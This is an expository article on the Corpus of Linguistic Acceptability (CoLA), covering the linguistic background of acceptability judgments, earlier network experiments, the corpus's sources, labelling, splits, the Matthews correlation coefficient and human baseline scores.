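# The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) as a test of grammatical knowledge in language models

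## Acceptability judgments before CoLA

The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) contains 10,657 English sentences from linguistics textbooks, books and articles. Each is labeled acceptable or unacceptable, nearly always following the judgment its author printed. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) introduced the corpus in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* to test whether neural networks acquire the grammatical knowledge that linguists attribute to speakers. It became widely known as one of the nine tasks in GLUE, a suite of English language-understanding tests released the same year with a public leaderboard. Linguists had been judging the acceptability of sentences in this way for about sixty years before CoLA.

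### Judgments as evidence

Generative linguistics, which grew out of Noam Chomsky's work in the 1950s, tries to write down the rules that speakers of a language follow without being aware of them. In 1957 Chomsky set the standard that such a set of rules, called a grammar, should generate all and only the strings of words that native speakers judge acceptable. Here, "generate" means that the rules define the set of strings. A grammar can fail by excluding sentences that speakers accept or by including strings that they reject. To detect the second error, linguists need examples of strings that speakers reject, but ordinary text contains almost none. A string's absence from a large library does not show that speakers would reject it, because most acceptable sentences are absent too.

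Linguists make up unacceptable examples themselves and mark them with an asterisk. Warstadt and his co-authors open their paper with a typical case, in which speakers accept *What did Betsy paint a picture of?* but reject *\*What was a picture of painted by Betsy?* Nobody learns this difference at school, and people with no training in grammar notice it immediately.

The two questions are formed from equally acceptable statements, *Betsy painted a picture of something* and *A picture of something was painted by Betsy*. In both, *what* replaces *something* and moves to the front. A rule that lets any noun phrase become a question word and move forward would generate both questions, so the asterisk on the second is evidence that the rule allows too much. The questions differ in where *what* leaves a gap, which is inside the object of *paint* in the good question and inside the subject of the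 sentence in the bad one. A linguist might conclude that question words cannot move out of a subject, and then look for other sentences that would confirm or refute this. Linguists use the term *island* for a phrase that a question word cannot move out of.

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ as little as possible, one acceptable and one not. It works like a controlled experiment, because the words and meaning stay almost the same and the one thing that changed must explain the difference in acceptability. Linguists usually judge their examples themselves or ask a few other native speakers, then publish a yes-or-no judgment. The reliability of this informal procedure became openly disputed after 2010.

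An asterisk records acceptability, which is how natural or possible a sentence sounds to native speakers. Grammaticality is a theoretical notion, whether a sentence conforms to a stated grammar, and acceptability is the evidence for it. For example, many listeners notice nothing odd in the phrase *this ever-changing world in which we live in*, because they have heard the pattern so often, but it is ungrammatical under a grammar that allows the preposition in only one place, either before *which* or at the end. Writers often blur the two terms. The abstract of the CoLA paper describes the labels as "grammatical or ungrammatical", and a footnote then separates the terms.

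Chomsky also distinguished linguistic competence, a speaker's unconscious knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a given occasion, which is limited by memory and attention. In *The cat that the dog that the man fed chased meowed*, the man fed the dog, the dog chased the cat, and the cat meowed. Each relative clause follows the same rules as the one in *the dog that the man fed*, yet readers give up on the whole sentence. The usual generative explanation is that the sentence is within speakers' competence but exceeds their working memory.

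We can't tell from a judgment alone which of the two produced it. Some researchers think that islands, too, result wholly or partly from processing limits. If so, the asterisk on the second Betsy question would at least partly reflect performance. The same uncertainty remains when such judgments are used as labels to train a model.

### Why put such judgments to a network

A program can translate or answer questions well with little grasp of grammar, because many applied tasks reward a good guess from the content words. Engineers therefore wanted a test that isolates grammar. A program that can tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones also has direct uses. *Unsupervised Prediction of Acceptability Judgements* (Lau, Clark and Lappin, 2015) mentions scoring the fluency of machine translation, marking essays and tutoring second-language learners.

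For linguists, the attraction was theoretical. Many generative linguists argue that children hear too little evidence to learn all of grammar by general means, and conclude that part of it is innate. A neural network starts with no rules of grammar. If it learned from text alone to separate acceptable from unacceptable sentences as native speakers do, that would provide what Lau and colleagues call a benchmark for what people could in principle achieve with the same learning method and richer input, since children also see, hear and interact. A network's failure would be weaker evidence about what can be learned, because a larger network or one with a different design may still succeed.

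### Four attempts, 1996 to 2016

The earliest of these experiments, *Natural Language Grammatical Inference* (Lawrence, Fong and Giles, 1996), used 552 examples from an introductory syntax textbook, most of them in minimal pairs. These were too few for a network to learn how each English word behaves, so the researchers used an existing parser to replace every word with a code for its part of speech and the kinds of phrase it combines with. *I am eager for John to be here* became, in one version, the string n4 v2 a2 c n4 v2 adv. The unacceptable *\*I am eager John to be here* became the same string without the c, the code for *for*. The researchers dropped examples where an acceptable and an unacceptable sentence had the same string.

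That left 373 strings for training and 100 for testing, half of them good and half bad, so guessing would score 50%. The best model was an Elman network, a simple recurrent network that processes a sentence step by step and feeds its internal state at each step into the next. It received only two codes at a time and correctly classified every training string and 74% of the test strings. Methods that received the whole sentence at once scored no higher than 65%. Lawrence and colleagues concluded that the recurrent networks "do learn a grammar", because a model that receives two codes at a time cannot classify the training strings without building up internal states.

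That seems too generous. A network can also use its internal states to memorise 373 strings, and one that fits its training data perfectly but misses a quarter of the new cases has probably done some of that. The researchers called 74% "quite low" and suspected that the test strings contained many structures with no counterpart in training, which is a shortage of data as much as a failure of learning. The follow-up, *Natural Language Grammatical Inference with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lawrence, Giles and Fong, 2000), kept the task, compared only recurrent networks, and tried to extract an explicit table of states and transitions from the trained networks. It could not make up for the small number of examples or for the words that the codes had erased.

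Unacceptable sentences are easy to produce automatically. In *Judging grammaticality*, Wagner, Foster and van Genabith (2009) set out to build a classifier to help people learning English. They made bad sentences from real ones by deleting a word, inserting one or changing the ending of a verb. Combining information from three language-processing techniques helped, but performance was uneven, and better on transcribed speech from less advanced learners. This method can supply plenty of examples, but the labels come from the procedure, without any speaker judging the sentences. Deleting *big* from *the big dog barked*, for example, leaves an acceptable sentence. When a change does make a sentence unacceptable, the error tends to be much cruder than the one in the Betsy pair.

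Lau and colleagues returned to human judges but replaced the yes-or-no label with a four-point scale. They took 2,500 sentences from the British National Corpus, a large sample of British English, used Google Translate to turn them into Norwegian, Spanish, Japanese or Chinese and back into English, and paid crowd workers to rate how natural the results sounded. They then trained several language models on about 100 million words of the same corpus. A language model learns from text which words tend to follow which, and uses this to assign a probability to any string of words. The main models were trained without any human ratings.

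The experiment went against a long tradition. In 1957 Chomsky had used *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* to argue that a sentence can be grammatical while being neither meaningful nor probable, and in 1969 he dismissed the notion of a sentence's probability as useless. Raw probability was indeed a poor guide to acceptability. Its correlation with the mean ratings was 0.32 for the best model, a recurrent network, where 1 is perfect agreement. Long sentences and rare words lower a sentence's probability but hardly affect how acceptable it sounds, and correcting for both raised the correlation to 0.53. The correlation was 0.42 for a model that predicted each word from the three before it, and 0.26 for a probabilistic phrase-structure grammar, the only one of these models that learned from annotated data.

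A correlation of 0.53 accounts for a little over a quarter of the variation in the ratings, which is respectable for models trained only on text. Lau and colleagues suggested that people may represent grammar as a matter of degree, with no sharp boundary between good and bad sentences, but they avoided strong claims about the mind. Their later article, *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability* (2017), argues that graded judgments do not fit a yes-or-no grammar and that acceptability does not simply reduce to probability. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reviews the 0.53 result and later experiments in which people's ratings drew closer together when the sentences appeared within a text.

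The sentences were the weak point for testing grammar in the linguists' sense. Machine translation introduces uncontrolled errors, often several to a sentence, and a low rating does not identify which one matters. The group also tested its models on linguists' examples, but that set was far smaller than CoLA.

*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen et al., 2016) thoroughly tests one rule, that English verbs agree in number with their subjects (*the kid plays*, *the kids play*). Choosing the right verb form depends on the structure of the sentence, because the subject need not be the noun nearest the verb. In *The keys to the cabinet in the hall are missing*, two singular nouns stand between *keys* and *are*, and a program that relied on the nearest noun would choose *is*.

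Their network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with a better memory than Elman's. It processes a sentence word by word and carries a list of numbers forward. At each word, components called gates, whose settings the network learns in training, determine how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new word to store and how much to pass on. This design makes it possible to retain the subject's number across many unrelated words, and the network mostly did so. Even when four nouns of the opposite number stood between subject and verb, its error rate was 17%. In one version of the experiment, the LSTM learned from whole sentences labelled only for whether they contained an agreement error. This is acceptability classification, the task of labelling one sentence at a time, for a single kind of error.

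The result covers only that one kind of error. Agreement is convenient to test because a researcher can create the violation automatically, by switching the verb from singular to plural. No such simple change will produce the Betsy question or the contrast between *eager* and *believe*. Speakers accept *I believe John to be here* and reject *\*I believe for John to be here*, the reverse of the pattern with *eager*. Someone who knows the construction has to judge sentences like these, and by 2016 thousands of such judgments had been published.

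### One sentence or two

Researchers can test a model's acceptability judgments by having it label single sentences or by comparing its responses to the two sentences in a minimal pair. The second method suits language models especially well. *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models* (2020) describes it as checking whether the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. This requires no training on labels, and because the two sentences have nearly the same words and length, the corrections that Lau's group needed are mostly unnecessary.

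Warstadt and colleagues chose single sentences for CoLA. Linguists mostly publish yes-or-no judgments of individual sentences, and the dominant theories make yes-or-no predictions about them, so a classifier's answers can be compared directly with both. Preferences between paired sentences are easier to collect but contain less information, since a model may rank the Betsy questions correctly without being able to tell whether the better one is acceptable. Judging single sentences is a harder task, however, and requires labelled training data.

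### Learning from ten thousand sentences

CoLA is about nineteen times the size of the 1996 textbook set and, unlike that set, keeps the words of each sentence. It is very large for a linguistics collection, but Warstadt and colleagues thought it was probably too small to train a recurrent network from scratch. The network would have to learn English vocabulary, word order and the acceptability judgments from the same ten thousand sentences.

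Because the labelled set is small, researchers train the network in two stages. They first pretrain it on a large amount of unlabelled text, using a task whose answers come from the text itself, such as predicting the next word. They then keep the sentence encoder, the part of the network that turns a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and attach a small classifier that learns from the labelled set to predict the label from those numbers. They can freeze the encoder, so that only the classifier learns from the labels, or fine-tune the whole network by continuing to adjust it in smaller steps. If the encoder is frozen, any grammatical information the classifier uses must already be in the encoder's output. Fine-tuning can change the encoder itself, which makes it harder to tell how much grammatical information was there beforehand.

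The first CoLA experiments used LSTM encoders, but the models that later reached the human score were transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. For each word, a transformer calculates weights for how relevant every other word is, and uses them to blend information from all of them into a new list of numbers for that word, instead of passing a memory along the sentence as an LSTM does. It repeats this over many layers. Because the calculation ignores word order, the network also receives a signal for each word's position.

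For grammar, the difference matters most when related words are far apart, which linguists call a long-distance dependency. In *What did Betsy paint a picture of?*, an LSTM has to carry information about *what* through six more words before it reaches the gap after *of*. A transformer can relate *of* to *what* in a single step, even if sixty words separated them.

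## How the corpus was built and labelled

Warstadt and two colleagues wanted unacceptable sentences with one clear fault each, so they collected every usable example from 23 linguistics publications. A linguist who makes up an example to argue a point about question words keeps the rest of the sentence simple, so an unacceptable example in a syntax book usually has only one fault. The publications appeared between 1967 and 2013, and the researchers picked them to cover different periods, topics and readerships.

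### The 23 publications

Three of the publications supplied 42% of the corpus. *English Syntax: An Introduction*, a 2008 undergraduate textbook by Jong-Bok Kim and Peter Sells, supplied the most, with 1,965 sentences. John Robert Ross's 1967 dissertation, *Constraints on Variables in Syntax*, supplied 1,029. It is about the limits on moving question words and other phrases, and it introduced the term "island" for a structure that such phrases can't be moved out of.

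Beth Levin's *English Verb Classes and Alternations* (1993), a reference book that sorts thousands of verbs by the sentence patterns they allow, supplied 1,459 of the corpus's sentences. For example, *load* allows both *Jessica loaded boxes on the wagon* and *Jessica loaded the wagon with boxes*, but *put* allows only the first pattern, so *\*Jessica put the wagon with boxes* is unacceptable. Linguists call the phrases that a verb combines with in this way its arguments, and a choice between two patterns an argument alternation.

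Kim and Sells's book is one of six syntax textbooks that together supplied 5,320 sentences, almost exactly half of the corpus. A handbook of syntax supplied 880, and fourteen research articles on narrower topics supplied the remaining 1,969. The last six publications in the table supplied sentences only for development and testing.

| Publication | Subject | Sentences | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
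| Kim and Sells, 2008 | Syntax textbook | 1,965 | 71.2% |
| Levin, 1993 | Verbs and their alternations | 1,459 | 69.0% |
| Ross, 1967 | Islands | 1,029 | 61.8% |
| Adger, 2003 | Syntax textbook | 948 | 71.9% |
| Baltin and Collins, 2001 | Handbook of syntax | 880 | 66.7% |
| Carnie, 2013 | Syntax textbook | 870 | 80.3% |
| Sportiche and colleagues, 2013 | Syntax textbook | 651 | 70.4% |
| Miller, 2002 | Syntax textbook | 426 | 84.5% |
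| Bresnan, 1973 | Comparatives | 259 | 69.1% |
| Culicover and Jackendoff, 1999 | Comparatives of the type *the more …, the less …* | 233 | 59.2% |
| Dayal, 1998 | *Any* and modality | 179 | 75.4% |
| Sag and colleagues, 1985 | Coordination (*and*, *or*) | 153 | 68.6% |
| Rappaport Hovav and Levin, 2008 | Dative alternation (*gave Dan a book*, *gave a book to Dan*) | 151 | 69.5% |
| Gazdar, 1981 | Coordination | 110 | 65.5% |
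| Goldberg and Jackendoff, 2004 | Resultatives (*wiped the table clean*) | 106 | 77.4% |
| Baltin, 1982 | Movement of phrases | 96 | 66.7% |
| Kadmon and Landman, 1993 | *Any* and negation | 93 | 81.7% |
| Sag, Wasow and Bender, 2003 | Syntax textbook | 460 | 70.9% |
| Williams, 1980 | Predication | 169 | 76.3% |
| Chung and colleagues, 1995 | Sluicing (*I saw someone, but I don't know who*) | 148 | 66.9% |
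| Sag, 1997 | Relative clauses | 112 | 57.1% |
| Jackendoff, 1971 | Gapping (*Bill ate the peaches, but Harry the grapes*) | 94 | 67.0% |
| Collins, 2005 | Passive | 66 | 68.2% |

About 7,500 of the sentences (70.5%) are acceptable and 3,150 are not. The share varies considerably between publications, and only partly as one would predict. Ross wrote about what speakers cannot say, and nearly two-fifths of his examples are unacceptable. But Kadmon and Landman wrote about *any*, a word that many sentences do not allow, and fewer than a fifth of their examples are unacceptable.

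### From printed judgment to label

Each sentence has the label 1 for acceptable or 0 for unacceptable. Wherever possible, the label follows the judgment printed by the publication's author, so a sentence marked with an asterisk gets a 0 and an unmarked sentence gets a 1.

Linguists also mark cases in between. A '?' usually means that a sentence is slightly odd, '??' that it is odder, and '\*?' that it is close to unacceptable. A '#' usually marks a sentence that is well formed but makes no sense or does not fit its context. Warstadt and colleagues dropped the examples with '?' or '#' and counted those with '??' or '\*?' as unacceptable. Fewer than 3% of the examples had any of these marks, so a different rule would have changed the corpus very little.

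Lau's group had found that people use the whole of a graded scale when they have one, so the small number does not show that acceptability is a yes-or-no matter. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledged this, but thought yes-or-no labels were good enough here because authors generally choose examples that are clearly good or clearly bad. That seems right for textbooks, but less obviously so for research articles, where an author may need a doubtful sentence to settle a dispute between two theories.

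The files come with a short guide, Warstadt, Singh and Bowman's *CoLA* (2018), which describes four columns: a code for the publication, the label, the author's original mark and the sentence. Researchers who would rather treat '??' as a middle grade can use the original mark to find those rows and relabel or remove them.

To check the printed labels, five linguistics PhD students judged only 200 of the sentences, and they mostly agreed with the labels. Some of the disagreements came from copying errors that had changed a sentence or dropped its asterisk. A dropped asterisk is the worse error because it reverses the label and leaves no sign of the mistake in the sentence.

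### Which unacceptable sentences stayed out

CoLA could include any acceptable example, but it could include an unacceptable one only if the fault was in the words themselves, because a classifier receives only the text of the sentence.

The corpus includes violations of word form (morphological), sentence structure (syntactic) and meaning (semantic). *\*Maryann should leaving* is a morphological violation because *should* requires *leave*. *\*What did Bill buy potatoes and?* is a syntactic violation because the gap after *and* is inside a coordinated phrase, *potatoes and something*, and such phrases are islands, which question words cannot move out of. *\*Kim persuaded it to rain* has the right forms in the right order, but it is a semantic violation because only something with a mind can be persuaded, and the *it* used with *rain* does not refer to anything.

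Warstadt and colleagues removed four other kinds of sentence by hand. The first is the pragmatic anomaly, as in *\*Bill fell off the ladder in an hour*. The sentence is odd because falls are quick, though it could make sense if the ladder were absurdly tall. Judging it takes knowledge of ladders and falling more than knowledge of grammar.

They also removed sentences that are unacceptable only under one reading. English does not allow *he* to refer to John in *He loves John*, so linguists mark that reading with an asterisk. The sentence is acceptable if *he* is another man. A classifier receives only the words, so there is no simple way to make it judge one reading and ignore the other.

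The corpus also excludes sentences that break schoolroom rules, such as *Prepositions are good to end sentences with*. Teachers have to teach these rules because children do not pick them up from the speech around them, and linguistic theory does not count them as part of a native speaker's knowledge of grammar.

Finally, the researchers removed sentences with invented words, such as *\*This train is arrivable*. The usual models of the time could not process words outside a fixed list. This reason is much weaker now, because most transformers split unfamiliar words into smaller pieces from their vocabulary, so they could at least process *arrivable*.

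These boundaries were hard to apply in practice. Hugging Face's *CoLA raw dataset*, a copy of the training file on a site where researchers share data and models, includes *Bill floated into the cave for hours* with the label 0 and *Bill floated down the river for hours* with the label 1. The first is bad because *for hours* does not suit an event that ends once Bill is inside. The problem is much like the one with the ladder, and it similarly goes away if one imagines Bill drifting in and out of the cave all afternoon. *The building is tall and tall* also has the label 0, though it is arguably pointless rather than ungrammatical.

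A sample sentence in the corpus's guide raises a similar doubt about meanings. The guide puts an asterisk on a question that begins *In which way is Sandy very anxious to see* and ends with an *if*-clause about whether the students can solve a homework problem. The asterisk is right if *in which way* asks how the students will solve the problem, because English does not let the phrase move out of an *if*-clause. But the phrase could also ask about the way in which Sandy is anxious, and on that reading the question is perhaps only clumsy. Under their own rule about meanings, the researchers might have left it out.

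The exclusions removed only unacceptable sentences, so they raised the share of acceptable ones. The same thing happened in *JCoLA* (2023), a Japanese corpus that also draws on textbooks, handbooks and articles about syntax. Its compilers removed sentences whose unacceptability depended on context, which left mostly acceptable examples of some constructions, such as ellipsis.

### Edits to the sentences

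Linguists save space by combining two examples into one. *Betsy buttered (\*at) the toast* means that the sentence is acceptable without *at* and unacceptable with it. Warstadt and colleagues wrote out both versions of such examples, labelling *Betsy buttered the toast* 1 and *Betsy buttered at the toast* 0. The two versions form a minimal pair, but many sentences in CoLA are not part of one.

They also restricted the vocabulary to the 100,000 most frequent words in the British National Corpus, so that a model would not fail on a sentence merely because it contained an unfamiliar word. *Unscrews* was not on the list, so *That new handle unscrews easily* became *That new handle detaches easily*. The new verb had to work in what linguists call the middle construction, in which the thing that someone acts on becomes the subject of an active verb. Here the handle is the subject, although somebody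 else unscrews it. *Detach* can be used this way, but *notice* cannot, and *\*That new handle notices easily* would have been an unacceptable sentence with the label 1. The label on a sentence changed like this rests on the researchers' judgment that the new verb behaves like the old one, since the original author never saw the new version.

Some examples in the literature are only phrases. One is *\*The Bill's book*, which shows that English does not allow both *the* and a possessor before a noun. The researchers extended it to *\*The Bill's book has a red cover* so that a model could not correctly reject the example just because it had no verb.

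### What six labels turn on

*They drank the pub dry* is acceptable, but *They drank the pub* is not. Both examples come from Goldberg and Jackendoff's article on resultatives, which are sentences that name the state an action leads to. The second is unacceptable because a pub is not something people can drink. Adding *dry* makes the pub the thing that ends up dry, so it no longer has to be drinkable. A model that checks only whether *pub* is a plausible object of *drank* would reject both sentences.

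The question *Who do you think that will question Seamus first?*, from Carnie's textbook, is labelled 0 (unacceptable). It would be acceptable without *that*, because the restriction on *that* applies when the question word is the subject of the embedded clause. When the question word is the object, *that* is acceptable, as in *Who do you think that Seamus will question first?* The two questions contain the same words, so a model that ignored word order would have to give them the same label.

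The corpus labels *Usually, any lion is majestic*, from Dayal's article, as unacceptable. *Any* and *usually* can each be used to make a general statement about a kind of animal, as in *Any owl hunts mice*, which the corpus labels acceptable, and *Usually, a lion is majestic*. The first sentence is unacceptable because it combines them. A reader who has never thought about *any* might well call it merely awkward.

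Ross's sentence *I said that my father, he was tight as a hoot-owl* has the label 1 (acceptable). A schoolteacher would strike out *he* because *my father* is already the subject, but people do talk like this, and the label depends on speech regardless of the standards of good writing.

*Books were sent to each other by the students* is bad, while *The magazines were sent by Mary to herself* is good. Phrases such as *each other* and *herself* must refer back to another phrase in the sentence. *Mary* comes before *herself*, but *the students* comes after *each other*. Moving *by the students* before *to each other* would fix the first sentence.

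The last example, *The horse raced past the barn fell*, is famous among psychologists of language. It means that the horse that somebody raced past the barn fell. Most readers take *raced* as the main verb and get stuck when they reach *fell*. *Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt and Bowman, 2019), which annotates the development sentences with the constructions they contain, lists it without an asterisk. The sentence is grammatical because it has the same structure as *The horse ridden past the barn fell*, which is easy to read, but it hardly sounds natural. The label follows the linguist's analysis here, so a model that responded like an ordinary reader would get it wrong.

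### Training, development and test sets

Warstadt and colleagues divided the corpus's 10,657 sentences into five parts. The in-domain sentences come from seventeen publications, with 8,551 for training, 527 for development (choosing between versions of a model and adjusting it), and 530 for the final test. The out-of-domain sentences come from the other six publications, with 516 for development and 533 for the final test.

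The two test sets are meant to detect two kinds of overfitting. A model that has memorised its training sentences will do badly on both. A model that has learned patterns specific to the seventeen publications in its training data, such as their common constructions and typical ways of making a sentence unacceptable, will do well on the in-domain test and worse on the out-of-domain test.

In-domain test sentences can closely resemble training sentences. The training file contains Culicover and Jackendoff's *The more you eat, the less you want* as acceptable, and the development set contains *\*The more you would want, the less you would eat* as unacceptable. Linguists print several variations on one example, and splitting the corpus by sentence scatters them across the sets. The resemblance does not always make the task easier, because a model that relied on it would label the second sentence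 acceptable. However, the in-domain sets contain few wholly new constructions.

The out-of-domain sentences come from publications that are not in the training data, but their grammar is not always unfamiliar. Of the 1,049 sentences, 460 come from Sag, Wasow and Bender's textbook, which covers many of the same topics as the five textbooks in the training data. The rest come from five articles, each on a single topic. These topics are not entirely new either, since passives and relative clauses appear in any syntax textbook.

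The paper gives the in-domain subtotal as 9,515, but the seventeen rows above it add up to 9,608, as do the three in-domain sets. The difference of 93 is exactly the number of sentences from Kadmon and Landman's article. The same slip seems to have affected the printed share of acceptable in-domain sentences, 71.3%. The share calculated from the rows is about 70.6%, and only that figure is consistent with the paper's 69.2% for out-of-domain sentences and 70.5% for the whole corpus. These errors don't affect the data files or the corpus total.

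The public files contain 9,594 labelled sentences, which is everything except the two test sets. Warstadt and colleagues kept the 1,063 test labels private and set up a competition page for each test set, where researchers could submit predictions for scoring. This stops people from accidentally tuning a model to the test, but someone could still cheat by looking up the labels in the books and articles the sentences came from.

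GLUE uses the same sentences but combines the in-domain and out-of-domain sets, so a single GLUE score mixes performance on both. The copy that Hugging Face distributes has 8,551 training, 1,043 development and 1,063 test sentences. PyTorch's *Source code for torchtext.datasets.cola* loads the 516 public out-of-domain development sentences under the name "test". A CoLA test score from this library therefore comes from a different and much smaller set than GLUE's, with labels that anyone can download.

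On 10 October 2019 Warstadt, Singh and Bowman deposited version 1.1 in New York University's archive as *CoLA* (2019). It contains the public sentences in raw form, but not the copy split into words and punctuation marks that the original guide describes. It adds Warstadt and Bowman's annotation of all 1,043 development sentences, with broad categories of construction in one file and finer ones in another. According to the guide, copyright in the sentences remains with the original authors or publishers. The compilers expected research use in the United States to count as fair use but gave no guarantee.

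### What the linguistics literature favours

Because CoLA includes all usable examples from each publication, a construction's weight in the corpus depends on how many examples of it linguists printed. In the annotated development set, 421 of the 1,043 sentences (40%) involve what Warstadt and Bowman call argument alternations, a broad category that includes passives, verbs with three or more arguments, and verbs with an argument added or left out. Examples from Levin's book make up nearly a seventh of the whole corpus, and their acceptability often depends on the individual verb. Recognising that *We rummaged papers through the desk* is bad and *The jeweller inscribed the ring with the name* is good requires knowing the verbs *rummage* and *inscribe*. A good score on such sentences reflects knowledge of vocabulary as well as of general rules.

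Errors of inflection and agreement are much rarer. The annotators found them in 62 development sentences, about 6%. These include wrong case (*\*Us love they*), wrong gender (*\*Sally kissed himself*) and wrong tense, as well as subjects that do not match their verbs. The contrast with 40% is a little unfair, because the 40% includes every sentence with the construction, good or bad, while the 6% includes only errors. Around 300 of the development sentences are unacceptable, and perhaps a fifth of those have errors of inflection or agreement. That is still a small share for a part of grammar that Linzen and colleagues had made a standard test of neural networks. Warstadt and colleagues suspected that their own networks did poorly on agreement partly because they saw so few such errors in training.

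A single article can also skew the sample of sentences for a construction. Chung and colleagues wrote about sluicing, in which a speaker leaves out everything in an embedded question except the question word, as in *I saw someone, but I don't know who*. In the development set, embedded questions and ellipsis occur together far more often than in ordinary English. Warstadt and Bowman trace this to the article and warn that the sentences under each heading are a sample from the literature, which may not represent the construction as a whole. A model's score on ellipsis therefore mostly reflects how well it handles sluicing.

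Compilers of later corpora in other languages faced the same choice of material. *JCoLA* takes its sentences from the linguistic literature, and its compilers called the resulting spread of constructions "extremely skewed", with more than 100 sentences for most phenomena and only about 10 for several others. *RuCoLA* (2022), for Russian, takes its in-domain sentences and labels from the same kind of source. For the out-of-domain set, its compilers collected judgments from speakers without expert training, partly because linguists' examples may not reflect the mistakes that speakers really make.

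Other corpora start from real mistakes. *NoCoLA* (2023), a Norwegian corpus, draws on texts by people learning Norwegian as a second language, so its errors reflect how often learners make them. *DaLA* (2025), a Danish corpus, also models its errors on real ones. This approach removes the linguists' bias but introduces another, because learners' errors depend partly on the languages they already speak, and learners can avoid constructions they are unsure of. Hardly anyone writes *\*What did Bill buy potatoes and?* in a school essay, so a corpus of essays would leave out much of the evidence CoLA was built to include.

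Warstadt and colleagues doubted that anyone could define a balanced set. Balancing a corpus requires an agreed list of constructions and an agreed weight for each, and linguists have neither. Weighting constructions by their frequency in ordinary text would almost eliminate islands, and the result of weighting them equally would depend on how finely the list divided them. The average development sentence also belongs to more than four of Warstadt and Bowman's finer categories, so adding sentences to one category changes the size of several others.

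## Scoring CoLA and measuring people on it

About 70% of CoLA sentences are acceptable, so a program that always answered "acceptable" would be right about that often. Warstadt and colleagues wanted a score that gives such a program no credit, so they chose the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which the biochemist Brian Matthews had used in 1975 to compare a protein's predicted structure with its observed one.

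### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Four counts describe how a program did:

- *a*: acceptable sentences that it labelled acceptable
- *b*: acceptable sentences that it labelled unacceptable
- *c*: unacceptable sentences that it labelled acceptable
- *d*: unacceptable sentences that it labelled unacceptable

Accuracy is (a + d)/N, where N is the total number of sentences. The MCC is the ordinary correlation between the corpus's labels and the program's answers, both coded as 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. A correlation is the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations, which are all easy to calculate when the variables contain only ones and zeros.

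The covariance is the share of sentences with a 1 in both columns, minus the share one would expect if the columns were unrelated: a/N − (a + b)/N × (a + c)/N. Because N = a + b + c + d, this simplifies to (ad − bc)/N². A column in which a share p of the entries are ones has the standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). That comes to √((a + b)(c + d))/N for the labels and √((a + c)(b + d))/N for the answers. The N² cancels in the division, leaving:

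MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

If you pair every acceptable sentence with every unacceptable one, ad in the top line is the number of pairs in which the program got both sentences right, and bc is the number in which it got both wrong. The score is 1 if every answer is right, −1 if every answer is wrong, and 0 on average if the answers are unrelated to the labels. GLUE multiplies the score by 100, so an MCC of 0.664 appears there as 66.4.

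The table shows three programs on 700 acceptable and 300 unacceptable sentences.

| Program | a | b | c | d | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "acceptable" | 700 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| Accepts freely | 630 | 70 | 150 | 150 | 78% | 0.44 |
| Rejects more often | 580 | 120 | 100 | 200 | 78% | 0.49 |

For the program that always answers "acceptable", the formula gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0. The other two have the same accuracy. The one that rejects more often gets 50 fewer acceptable sentences right and 50 more unacceptable sentences right. It scores higher because 50 is a sixth of the unacceptable sentences but a fourteenth of the acceptable ones. Its MCC is (580 × 200 − 120 × 100)/√(700 × 300 × 680 × 320), or 104,000/213,766.

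F1, another common score, has the same weakness as accuracy. It combines the share of a program's "acceptable" answers that are right with the share of acceptable sentences that the program identifies. A program that always answers "acceptable" would get 0.82 out of 1.

### Five students and 200 sentences

CoLA's first human score comes from the five PhD students who checked the labels for Warstadt and colleagues. The students, all native English speakers, judged 100 in-domain and 100 out-of-domain development sentences one at a time. On average, they agreed with CoLA's labels on 86.1% of the sentences, and their mean MCC was 0.697. Warstadt and Bowman report that the best student had an MCC of 0.726.

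The researchers also took the majority vote of the five, but the published figures for it conflict. The text of the 2018 paper gives 87% agreement and an MCC of 0.713. Its results table gives 87% and 0.695 for the in-domain half and 91% and 0.815 for the out-of-domain half, which makes 89% agreement overall. Warstadt and Bowman's 2019 paper gives an MCC of 0.761.

The table is consistent with the 2019 paper, since scores of 0.695 and 0.815 on the two halves should combine to about 0.76. The 87% in the 2018 text may be the in-domain figure, mistakenly given as the overall one, but that would not explain the 0.713. If 89% is right, the majority disagreed with 11% of the labels, not the 13% that the paper reports and others have repeated.

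The difference between 87% and 89% is four of the 200 sentences. With a sample this small, the standard formula for sampling error gives the majority's MCC an uncertainty of about 0.1 either way, so both 0.713 and 0.761 are rough estimates. The gap between the two halves could also be largely chance.

Carelessness explains little of the students' disagreement with the corpus. If each student had been right 86.1% of the time and made mistakes independently, the majority vote would have matched about 98% of the labels. It matched 87% or 89%, so the students mostly disagreed with the corpus on the same sentences. The average student matched the group's majority on 93% of the sentences, though this figure is slightly inflated because the majority includes the student's own vote.

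### Crowdworkers and the GLUE figure

Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured people on all nine GLUE tasks with the same method. They hired crowdworkers with no special training. For CoLA, each worker read short instructions and practised on 20 development sentences, with a button that revealed the right answers. Workers had to get 65% of these right to continue. Someone who always clicked "acceptable" would usually have passed. Nangia and Bowman kept the threshold low because their platform let workers change an answer after seeing the correct one.

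Five workers then labelled each of 500 randomly chosen test sentences, and their majority vote scored 66.4. GLUE's leaderboard uses this figure as its human score for CoLA.

The score of 66.4 is 4.9 points below the students' 71.3. Nangia and Bowman attribute the gap to the students' expertise, which is plausible, but the two groups judged different sentences, and the sampling error on 500 sentences is about seven points either way. If the students' true figure is 76.1, the gap is nearly ten points and expertise becomes a more plausible explanation.

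Nangia and Bowman also looked at the test sentences on which all five workers agreed. The workers scored 83.6 on these, while BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, scored 69.2, compared with 60.5 on the full test. Requiring agreement removes sentences that are hard to judge and sentences for which the instructions gave the workers too little guidance. BERT had learned from the whole training set, so vague instructions should not have hurt it. Its gain of almost nine points therefore suggests that many of the removed sentences were hard in themselves.

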